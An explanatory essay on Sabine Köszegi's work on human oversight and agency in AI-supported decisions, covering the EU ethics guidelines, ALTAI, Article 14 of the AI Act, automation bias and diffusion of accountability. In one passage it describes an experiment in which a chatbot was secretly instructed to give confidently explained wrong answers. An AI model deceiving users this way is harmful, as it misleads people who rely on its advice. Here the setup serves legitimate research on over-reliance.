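# Sabine Köszegi on human oversight and human agency in AI-supported decisions

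## Köszegi's work and the EU requirement of human agency and oversight

Sabine Theresia Köszegi, a professor at TU Wien in Vienna, argues that decision-support systems tend to turn the person who formally decides into a go-between, who passes on what the system proposes and still takes the blame when the proposal is wrong. She concludes that an organisation does not secure oversight merely by placing a human in the process.

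Köszegi's field is labour science, which studies how people work and how the organisation of their work affects them. According to TU Wien's short biography, *Sabine Köszegi*, she studied business administration in Vienna and Illinois, took her doctorate at the University of Vienna, and has been professor of labour science and organization at TU Wien since 2009. She publishes in English as Koeszegi. She has worked in policy advice since 2017, including as chair of the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. b2match's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, her speaker profile for a Vienna conference in November 2024, also lists her as a member of the federal government's and the City of Vienna's advisory boards on AI, and as chair of the UNESCO advisory board on the ethics of AI in Austria.

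A benefits office illustrates her terms. A caseworker opens a claim for housing support, and a program that has already processed the applicant's income, rent and household details recommends refusal. The caseworker can accept the recommendation or change it, and signs the letter either way. An automated or algorithmic decision system (ADS) is a system like this one, in which algorithms replace human judgement wholly or in part, together with the setting in which people use it. Here, the setting includes the office's targets and the minutes it allows for each file. Human agency is the caseworker's capacity to make the decision and own it, rather than pass on the system's decision. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people monitor the system and intervene in it, override it or stop it. An office can have oversight without much agency, because it may have an override button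 for years that no caseworker feels confident enough to press.

### The expert group and its guidelines

Both ideas entered EU policy through a committee on which Köszegi sat. In April 2018 the European Commission announced a strategy for artificial intelligence, and that June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group had to produce ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. In an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, written while the group was still at work, Köszegi says the Commission selected her as an expert in labour science with a research background in decision support systems. She describes the group's discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

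Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, gives a similar account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She reports that the group met nine times in person and had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it, a timetable that critics inside and outside the group thought far too short. Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether artificial general intelligence belonged among the ethical risks. Smuha does not list human oversight among the most controversial points.

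The AI HLEG's first draft, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, came out on 18 December 2018. It contained ten requirements and treated agency and oversight separately. One requirement, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", dealt with control over systems. Another, on respect for human autonomy, dealt mostly with consumers, covering manipulative nudging, recommender systems and virtual assistants. The caseworker's situation fell under oversight. There the group wrote that governance mattered particularly where AI suggests or takes decisions about individuals, which it called algorithmic decision support. It added that a user "in a work or decision-making environment" must be free to deviate from the system's recommendation. The draft also listed questions for organisations to ask themselves, including one about a "stop button".

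The group received more than 500 comments during a six-week consultation and published the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group set out four principles under the ethical heading (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them. One is human agency and oversight. The other six are technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

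In the final guidelines, the group combined two separate headings from the draft into one and put it first. The guidelines are voluntary. Smuha recounts that after critics objected that only people can deserve trust, the group added a passage saying that "trustworthy" referred to the whole socio-technical system, including the people who develop, deploy and use the technology. Köszegi similarly treats an ADS and its workplace as one system.

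The first requirement has three parts. Under fundamental rights, the group asks for an impact assessment before development begins if a system could infringe those rights. Under human agency, it asks that users get the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. This part also repeats people's right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, not to be subject to a decision made by automated processing alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

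The third part, human oversight, contains the definitions that later writers, Köszegi included, keep using. The group distinguished three forms.

| Form | Definition in the guidelines | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system | The caseworker can change each recommendation before the letter goes out |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system's operation | A specialist team helps to set the system up and watches refusal rates, while letters go out unread |
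| Human-in-command | A person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it | The head of the agency decides whether to use the system for housing claims at all, and how much discretion caseworkers keep |

The group wrote that the first form, human intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-in-command can include deciding not to use a system in a given situation and ensuring that somebody can override the system's decisions. Köszegi later tied each form to a class of decisions, which the guidelines do not do.

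Under the guidelines, how much oversight a system needs depends on its area of use, its risks and the other safeguards in place. Griesel and Matschak (2025) conclude in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that an organisation could therefore make up for limited human supervision with intensive testing. The draft called for more testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increased, whereas the final version calls for them as a human's ability to oversee the system decreases. The final wording at least allows for the possibility that a person is present but can do little.

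### The assessment list

The guidelines ended with a trial list of questions for organisations that build or use AI. Some questions, close to Köszegi's subject, were about how an organisation divides tasks between people and an AI system used in a work process, and whether it has safeguards against overconfidence in the system or overreliance on it.

Organisations tried the list out between June and December 2019. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed on 17 July 2020, after a pilot in which, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page, more than 350 stakeholders took part. It is a questionnaire for self-assessment, and nobody checks the answers. An organisation first states whether its system is self-learning or autonomous and which of the three forms of oversight it has chosen. Among the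 questions that follow are these:

- Have the people who exercise oversight had specific training in how to do it?
- Is there a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely when needed?
- Are there ways to detect and respond to undesirable effects on the user or on the person whom the decision concerns?
- Could the system de-skill the workforce, so that people lose abilities they no longer practise, and what has the organisation done to counteract this?
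- Do workers understand how the system operates, and what it can and cannot do?

The first three questions belong to ALTAI's section on human agency and oversight. The last two come under societal and environmental well-being, with the other questions about work. Köszegi presents the two groups side by side, and her selection includes a question on how a system may affect the attribution of capabilities and accountabilities at work. This suits her argument because a caseworker who has lost the skill to judge a claim is poorly placed to oversee the program that judges it. An organisation that fills in ALTAI section by section could easily miss this connection between skills and oversight.

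The group's mandate ended in July 2020 with ALTAI and a set of recommendations for particular sectors. The European Commission later wrote that the seven requirements were guiding its next legislative steps.

### From guideline to Article 14

The Commission had already set out the first of those steps in February 2020, in a White Paper on AI that took up the group's requirements and proposed several forms of oversight. Griesel and Matschak list four: a human reviews and validates the system's output before it takes effect; the output takes effect at once, but a human can review and revise it later; a human monitors the system in operation and can intervene or switch it off; or the designers build in limits at which the system hands the decision over to a person. The Commission's own example of the first measure was the refusal of a social security claim, which is a caseworker's job. In 2021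 the Commission went further for policing, migration and asylum, where AI was never to be a stand-alone decision maker and a human should always make the final decision.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, cite the 2019 guidelines and list their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Article 14 makes human oversight binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits.

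Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop such systems or have them developed) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Some the provider builds in; others it specifies for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Whether these are the right parties to bind is a matter of dispute. The provider must supply the system in such a form that the people in charge of oversight can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate,

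- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias";
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, an extra rule requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

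The stop button goes back through ALTAI to the draft of December 2018, and the clause on automation bias has a forerunner in the trial list's question about overreliance. This clause is the closest to Köszegi's concern because the article applies it especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The clause requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and the article sets no test of whether this awareness changes their decisions.

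These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

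### Köszegi's part in the requirement

Köszegi's contribution to the wording is hard to establish. She belonged to the group, the draft lists her alphabetically among its members, and all the members signed the final version without a dissenting opinion. Oran, in *What digital change has to do with autonomy and self-determination*, an article on TU Wien's news pages, calls her a coauthor of the guidelines, which is a fair description but applies equally to the 51 other members. Neither Oran's article nor Köszegi's own account in *ERCIM News* connects her with the requirement on human agency and oversight in particular. The signatures reflect the group's consensus on the document as a whole, but Smuha points to a warning on its first page that members do not necessarily agree with every statement.

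The content alone does not show what Köszegi contributed. The draft's sentence about deviating from a recommendation at work, and the later questions on the division of tasks, overreliance and de-skilling, fit her background as a labour scientist who had studied decision support. But Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation sat in the same group, and the questions about work could as easily have come from him. At least one of the terms was already in use. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for a "human-in-command" approach in a 2017 opinion, and its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, later joined the expert group.

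The dates of Köszegi's publications do not settle the question either. She was thinking about agency before the guidelines existed. In 2018 she and Setareh Zafari published *Machine Agency in Socio-Technical Systems*, which she has since cited for the view that AI cannot meet the requirements for moral agency and accountability. Most of her writing on oversight came after the guidelines, and in it she applies the requirement without claiming to have drafted it. In a 2020 essay, which Oran summarises, she argued that people who delegate decisions to automated systems feel less and less in control of them and less responsible for them, and she presented the group's guidelines as part of the answer. In later work she offers the ALTAI questions as prompts for discussion.

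## How decision support moves agency from people to systems

To explain why a person in the loop can fail to oversee anything, Köszegi takes three ironies from *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, and applies them to decisions at work. The paper, which Köszegi sometimes dates to 1986, describes how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators.

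In *Automated/Algorithmic Decision Systems*, her slides for a summer school in Vienna, Köszegi (2022) says that engineers automate to replace operators they regard as unreliable and inefficient. The operators are left with two jobs, watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Köszegi sees an irony in each of these jobs, and another in how the engineers divided the work.

Designers automate the tasks that are easy to automate, which are not always the ones people would be glad to lose, such as stressful, unhealthy or monotonous work. In a benefits office, for example, a program can easily compare income with rent. The caseworker still does the tasks that the designers could not turn into rules, and signs the decision.

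Stepping in takes skill, and people lose skills they don't use. A caseworker who has accepted a program's recommendations for three years may have to judge a claim unaided, and it will probably be an unusual one because the program handles the ordinary ones.

Monitoring is also awkward because an organisation installs a machine that supposedly does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a 2023 lecture for an Austrian trade union, Köszegi adds that people now have to monitor opaque systems whose results nobody can explain to them. In one respect this is harder in an office than in a factory, because a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one, while a failing plant tends to set off an alarm.

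### From decision-maker to go-between

Bainbridge's ironies concern the work that automation leaves for people, and Köszegi is equally interested in how those people come to see their job. Koeszegi, Zafari and Grabler (2024) argue in *The computer says no* that when an organisation delegates decision tasks to an ADS, people also come to attribute agency to the system. Expectations of both the system and the human working with it then change. The human may trust the system too much and lose autonomy and self-efficacy, the belief that they can do a task well.

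According to Köszegi's lectures, organisations intend the worker to decide about the client, with the system supporting the worker. In her 2026 lecture *Der überflüssige Mensch* ("The Superfluous Human"), she says that in practice the AI tends to decide, and the worker mediates between it and the client. An office can move from the first arrangement to the second without changing its software, job descriptions or override button.

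The phrase "the computer says no" comes from a sketch in the British comedy show *Little Britain*. A mother brings her daughter to hospital about her tonsils, and the receptionist insists that the girl is booked for a hip operation because that is what the computer shows. In Köszegi's retelling, the receptionist types in the mother's first objections. She is a human in the loop, but she leaves the decision to the computer.

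Köszegi's main evidence that decision support moves agency from people to systems is a Swedish study. *The Computer Says No!* (Wihlborg, Larsson and Hedström, 2016) examined automated decision-making in public authorities, including the assessment of who is eligible for government benefits. Officials had previously worked through the application material and reached a decision themselves. With the new system, they entered the information and the system proposed a decision, for which they remained formally responsible. In interviews, they increasingly described themselves as mediators between the system and the applicants who "just keep the system running". They reasoned that because the system had taken all the information into account, there could be no doubt about its proposal. They rated its competence highly, and their own competence and capacity to act lower by comparison.

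The officials' reasoning is flawed because a system can process all the data entered and still be wrong. The form may have no field for a fact that matters, a figure may be mistyped, or the designers may have misread the rule. Köszegi holds that human judgement includes asking what is relevant in a case and what one does not yet know, whereas an ADS works with the data it has, towards goals that somebody else has set. Officials who take complete data as proof of a correct result have stopped asking those questions, so they have no reason to press the override button, however well it works.

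Interviews are good evidence of how officials see their role but weaker evidence of how often they let a wrong proposal through, and Köszegi gives no error rates from before and after the change. Wihlborg and colleagues also suggested that an official can form an alliance with the citizen as well as with the system, so the shift is not automatic. Their paper probably belongs to a larger Örebro University project, *The computer says no!*, which has Hedström as its contact. The project, now completed, comprised four ethnographic case studies, at the Swedish Transport Agency, the student finance agency CSN and two municipalities.

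### Who hands the decision over

Of the studies Köszegi uses to explain the role shift, only the Swedish one observed people in their own jobs. In the others, lay people used a system briefly, with no client waiting and no career at stake. These studies can isolate causes that interviews cannot, but their results may not apply to a caseworker with ten years' experience.

In Denmark, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) asked lay people to sort waste for recycling. An AI system suggested a classification for each item and gave a confidence score. Overall, people sorted better with the system than without it. Köszegi contradicts herself on how they rated their own performance. She describes the people with AI support as underconfident and then, in contrast, as overconfident. The contrast makes sense only if the underconfident people were those who worked without the system. On that reading, people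 without the system underestimated how well they did, and people with it overestimated how well they did.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the Swedish officials thought less of their own abilities compared with the system. Both findings could hold if people become more confident in the results they produce with a system but less confident in what they could do without it, which would be bad for oversight.

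Papachristos and colleagues (2021) then analysed what participants in the same experiment had expected of the system, and found four roles:

- **Mirror:** the user wants to hear their own decision confirmed, like the queen in *Snow White*.
- **Assistant:** the user decides and takes the system's help.
- **Guide:** the user expects the system to judge better and lets it lead.
- **Oracle:** the user treats the system's answer as the answer.

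People who thought they were fairly good at sorting waste treated the system as a mirror or an assistant, and ignored it when it disagreed with them unless they were very unsure. People who rated their own skill as modest or low treated it as a guide or an oracle. They all used the same program, so its design alone can't have determined how agency was divided between person and system. Users' beliefs about their own skill also mattered. This provides a mechanism for Köszegi's argument. If working with a system lowers a caseworker's self-efficacy, a caseworker who first used it as an assistant may come to treat it as an oracle.

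Wouters and colleagues (2019) found a more extreme case when they had a display with face-recognition software classify people by gender, ethnicity, age, emotional state and personality. Some of the classifications were obviously incorrect, yet some people began to question their view of themselves. One reasoned that the display must be right because computers are better than humans at drawing such conclusions. Nobody had pressured these people to agree, and each of them knew more about their own character than a camera could. The case illustrates how far deference can go, but Köszegi reports the reaction only for some participants, so we can't tell from it how common such deference is.

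### Trusting too much and too little

Köszegi also worries about mistakes other than deference. Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, leads to complacency, in which people no longer monitor the system properly. A caseworker with automation bias discounts the payslip that contradicts the recommendation and, once complacent, doesn't open the file at all.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice. Köszegi cites He and colleagues (2023), who link overestimating one's own competence to relying too little on AI advice. Warning staff about one of these failures risks encouraging the other, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only automation bias.

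Some of the research on trust that Köszegi cites complicates her diagnosis. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people readily prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human expert's, while experts rely on algorithms much less. Filiz and colleagues (2023) found that people become more reluctant to use an algorithm as the consequences of the decision grow more serious. Both findings suggest that a benefits official, as an expert making a serious decision, should defer less than a lay person sorting rubbish, yet the Swedish officials still deferred. Perhaps workplaces add pressures that experiments leave out, such as case targets or the knowledge that management chose the system. If so, laboratory studies would understate how much experts defer at work, but a single case study is weak evidence for this.

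Köszegi argues that missing feedback makes both failures worse over time. People who never learn whether their decisions were right cannot correct their opinion of themselves or of the system. Self-assured people keep overruling good advice and still feel competent, while unsure people keep trusting bad advice as their competence declines. Benefits offices are poor places to learn from mistakes, because claimants who win an appeal may do so months later before a different body, and those who give up leave no trace of the error.

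Deferring to the system also leads to deskilling. Caseworkers who defer get less practice and become worse at spotting errors, which gives them better reason to defer. Automation can also change which skills a job requires. Köszegi's example, from Smith and colleagues (2010), is electronic vote counting. Counting ballots by hand is a simple routine, but running the machines requires knowledge of algorithms and data security, and operating errors can replace counting errors.

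### What a group of people stops knowing

The losses described so far fall on individuals. Fügener and colleagues (2021) studied groups, using controlled experiments and simulations. With AI advice, people's answers became more accurate and more alike, but people lost some of their unique human knowledge, meaning what they know and an AI does not. The researchers compared such people to "Borgs", the cyborgs of *Star Trek*, who perform well and have no individuality. In the simulations, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

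Making each member of a group more accurate can make the group less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five caseworkers each judge a claim correctly 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right about 84 per cent of the time, because the others usually outvote one person's mistake. Now suppose all five follow a program that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each caseworker is ten percentage points more accurate, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

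Caseworkers rarely decide claims by vote, so most offices would not notice this loss directly, but it matters wherever an organisation relies on a second opinion. For instance, the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match adds little protection if both have learned to accept whatever the system proposes.

### Generative AI and cognitive surrender

The systems in these studies mostly classify something or propose a decision. A chatbot can also draft the assessment, give the reasons and answer objections to them, which leaves the person less to do. In her 2026 lecture, Köszegi argues that current AI systems undermine people's abilities in the long run because companies design them to give immediate and complete answers, with no claim to truth and without ever saying no. She warns that short-term efficiency gains endanger the long-term ability of individuals, organisations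 and society to innovate.

Köszegi explains how this shift happens by drawing on Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The paper distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool to support their own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. A caseworker is offloading if she has a chatbot add up twelve months of irregular income, but has surrendered if she pastes in the file and signs the reply without checking it. Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias, since the person stops deliberating altogether. They do not consider it always irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

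They tested the idea in three experiments with short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, confidently explained, to others.

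In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a fairer measure. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 31.5 per cent for people with a misleading chatbot available. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. This matches the likelier reading of the Danish result.

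On her slide about these experiments, Köszegi writes that neither incentives for correct answers nor feedback can cancel the effect, and that performance gets even worse under time pressure. The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested incentives and feedback. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Its last two columns include puzzles on which participants did not open the chatbot.

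| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, without incentives and feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Köszegi is right that the effect persists, but her slide omits that people who received incentives and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers in 42.3 per cent of cases, against 20.0 per cent for those who didn't. Her "neither … nor" may also suggest that incentives and feedback were tested separately. Shaw and Nave gave the same people both, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Still, the table supports much of her pessimism. Incentives and feedback improved accuracy in all three columns, but the accuracy gap between people with a right chatbot and those with a wrong one hardly narrowed, from about 38 points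 to 35. People tried harder but still depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The omitted result would even have helped her case, since she blames missing feedback for much of what goes wrong at work.

Her remark about time pressure needs more qualification. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy among people with chatbot access from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent. But it cut accuracy on puzzles without a chatbot by about as much, from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, so the time limit accounts for the drop. Regular users of the chatbot still solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles under time pressure when the chatbot was set to give correct answers. Hurried caseworkers may therefore have good reason to rely on a system that is usually right, and relying on it makes its occasional errors harder to catch.

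These findings all come from volunteers solving seven puzzles, but the lecture also draws on research closer to working life. Köszegi concludes from a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) with experienced management consultants that AI support helps only when the task suits the system's abilities, and that even specialists find it hard to tell when it does. She also cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that people with more confidence in their own abilities put more critical thought into their work with generative AI. That study relied on self-reports, but its pattern matches what Papachristos and colleagues found among the waste sorters.

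A session of seven puzzles cannot show whether skills decay, so Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of colonoscopy at several centres. In it, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors became worse at diagnosing without AI after they had worked with it. The study cannot rule out other causes for the decline. But the doctors were specialists doing their own work, and they would need the same diagnostic skill to notice that the system had missed something.

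## Responsibility without control, and Köszegi's remedies

A caseworker who has stopped checking the program's proposals still signs the letters. Köszegi's argument about accountability starts from that signature and runs roughly as follows:

1. When an organisation delegates a decision to an ADS, part of the control over the decision passes from the person to the system.
2. The organisation still holds the person accountable for the outcome.
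3. The system cannot be accountable in the person's place, because AI does not meet the requirements for moral agency.
4. Responsibility for a wrong decision therefore falls on someone who did not control it, or it disappears.

Koeszegi and colleagues warn of this disappearance under the name "diffusion of accountability".

The argument also needs the moral premise that nobody should bear responsibility for what they cannot control. In her 2023 union lecture, Köszegi asks whether we can give people responsibility if they have no control over processes and results, and most readers will answer no. The last step is easier to dispute, because some of the control that a caseworker loses goes to people rather than to the software. Designers chose the data and the goal, and managers bought the program and set the time allowed for each file. These people can bear responsibility, so the conclusion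 holds only if we consider just the caseworker and the program. One of Köszegi's remedies, making management answerable, depends on managers being able to bear responsibility.

### The fingerprint examiner

Köszegi's main example comes from *Automating the Public Sector and Organizing Accountabilities* (Smith, Noorman and Martin, 2010), which studies how automation affects accountability in public services, from simple transactions to fingerprint analysis. A fingerprint system searches a database and recommends the most likely match, and an expert then decides whether the prints come from the same person. Some experts could not explain how the decision had come about. If the police accuse an innocent person, they can blame the expert, who made the final decision, but not entirely, because the system contributed to it. The case therefore shows both outcomes in Köszegi's conclusion.

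The order in which candidates are listed may reduce an expert's control over a decision. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Wertheim, Fraser-MacKenzie and Walajtys (2012) inserted 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. Each list held 15 prints, and the researchers varied the position of the true match. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

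The examiners were specialists doing their own job, so this is better evidence of deference at work than anything from the waste-sorting experiment. It also suggests that the first premise is a matter of degree, because the examiners lost some control even though they could compare every print for themselves and nobody had told them to trust the order of the list.

### Wagner's quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process in which a human serves as a rubber stamp. One of his three cases is the border search. An algorithm combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability above which they search someone.

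The officer formally makes the decision, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from the system, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate it. Even a search that finds nothing is useful for this, so an officer has no reason to skip one just because a traveller seems harmless. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, while no framework makes the software's developers liable for theirs. Some officers can help adjust the algorithm later, but that doesn't help the traveller they are dealing with now.

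The evidence for this case is weaker than the argument. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. His figure of 12 seconds per traveller is for ordinary border checks, and he infers from it that officers get little more time for the system's leads.

Wagner's criteria are more useful than the case. A process is more likely to be quasi-automated if the human has little time, few qualifications, little support, incomplete information or no authority to change the result, or has to adapt to the system. Heavy personal liability is also a warning sign, since it suggests that the organisation put the person there to take the blame. Wagner also expects a real decision-maker to overrule the machine regularly. A low rate of overruling is ambiguous, however, because caseworkers would also seldom overrule an excellent program. An office would need to check a sample of the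 accepted proposals to find out whether caseworkers were right to accept them.

Quasi-automation matters legally because some protections, such as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, cover only fully automated decisions, and a company might escape them by adding a human signature. Köszegi, following Wagner, overstates this when she writes that such rules do not apply once humans sign off automated decisions. As Wagner notes, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that human review must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, where it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

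The remaining problem is largely one of proof. A refused applicant sees a caseworker's name on the letter but cannot know whether the caseworker spent twenty minutes on the file or ten seconds. It is also not settled what a meaningful review consists of. The Dutch data protection authority was still asking for views on this in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

Köszegi also applies the term too broadly when she reports that Wagner regards decision-making with an ADS as quasi-automation. Wagner uses it only for cases where the human has responsibility but little agency, and he wants the rules for full automation to cover those cases too. He would also match each person's liability to their agency. His model is EU aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for acts in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence.

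### Feeling responsible for a crash

Köszegi cites studies by Kim and Hinds (2006) and Furlough and colleagues (2021) in which people put more of the blame on a system as its autonomy grew. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much choice the human had. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had seven seconds to pick one of up to six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

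People who had only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less. This fits the view, common among philosophers, that people are morally responsible only if they caused the outcome and knew enough about what they were doing. The responsibility they did not feel was not shifted to the developer, since ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about whether ratings of the AI changed.

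The same people made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, and only they gained from the AI's restrictions. In this experiment, then, the safety benefit appeared only where the human had nothing left to contribute. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

People felt about as responsible with two options as with six. This is encouraging for designers, who can remove bad options without making users feel like bystanders, but it should worry anyone who treats a sense of responsibility as a sign of control. Faas and colleagues warn of "pseudo-choices", and their own participants had one. They could always reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. A caseworker has something similar if overruling the program takes a two-page justification and a supervisor's approval while thirty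 files wait. These findings concern what lay people felt in a simulation, so they cannot establish who deserves the blame.

### Matching oversight to the decision

Some of Köszegi's remedies concern what an organisation hands over to a system. She would match the form of oversight to the decision, as the table shows. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Decision | Köszegi's recommendation | In the benefits office |
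|---|---|---|
| Fast, standardized and frequent, in a well-defined context, with little harm from an error | Human-in-command | Reminding applicants of missing documents |
| Uncertain in its outcome, with significant ethical issues | Human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop | Refusing a claim |
| In need of high transparency | People decide without a system | Granting an exception for hardship |

The principle is sensible, and the guidelines also tie oversight to risk. However, Köszegi does not test this particular allocation, and it is awkward that she prescribes a human in or on the loop for serious decisions after arguing that a human in the loop tends to become a go-between. An organisation can use the table only to decide where to put a person, and whether that person can do anything there depends on the other remedies.

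Her use of "human-in-command" is more problematic. On a 2022 slide, Köszegi ranks the three forms by how much humans can intervene and places human-in-command lowest. On the 2023 version, she adds the label "out of the loop". Yet on both slides, people still decide when and how to use the system and whether to override it. In the EU guidelines, too, the person in command oversees the system's whole activity and can decide not to use it, which makes the low ranking hard to justify.

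The ranking makes sense if it measures only how closely a person follows individual decisions. The head of an agency, for example, may oversee a benefits program without ever opening a file. But the guidelines' definition is about who governs the system, and people need to govern a system that refuses claims at least as much as one that sends reminders.

An office that applies the table literally could make two mistakes. It might put a caseworker in the loop for refusals and conclude that it needs no one in command, or it might class a task as low-stakes and stop monitoring it. Suppose a program underpays 100,000 households by two euros a month. Each error does little harm, but together they cost claimants 2.4 million euros a year, and only someone who looks at the system's overall activity is likely to notice.

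It is safer to ask separately who answers for the system as a whole, including the decision to use it, and how closely people should monitor its individual decisions. Every system needs someone named as responsible for it as a whole. Köszegi's table helps with the second question, provided the reader takes "human-in-command" in its top row to mean that nobody reviews individual cases. The ambiguity of that term also affects ALTAI, because an organisation that ticks "human-in-command" may be reporting either close control by its leadership or no case-by-case review.

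### Leaving some decisions to people

For decisions that need high transparency, Köszegi follows Ivanov (2022) and would leave the ADS out entirely. The person deciding then has both control and responsibility, so the accountability problem Köszegi describes does not arise. She can also argue that human judgement draws on experience and emotion, which an ADS lacks.

Keeping a decision human makes it clear who is responsible for it, but does not guarantee that the person can say what the decision rested on. The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts, whose criticism of oversight Köszegi adopts, describes a 1943 study by Sarbin in which university counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students from interviews, personality tests and much other information. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude score did slightly better. Those two numbers accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in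 the students' actual grades but 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had far more information than the formula and still relied too heavily on the same two numbers.

### Gatekeeping by management

Cutts argues against the belief that human discretion at the moment of decision can make up for a doubtful tool. Her main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses the risk of reoffending. Loomis challenged the use of the scores, but the state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because judges could exercise discretion and disregard a score that did not fit the other evidence.

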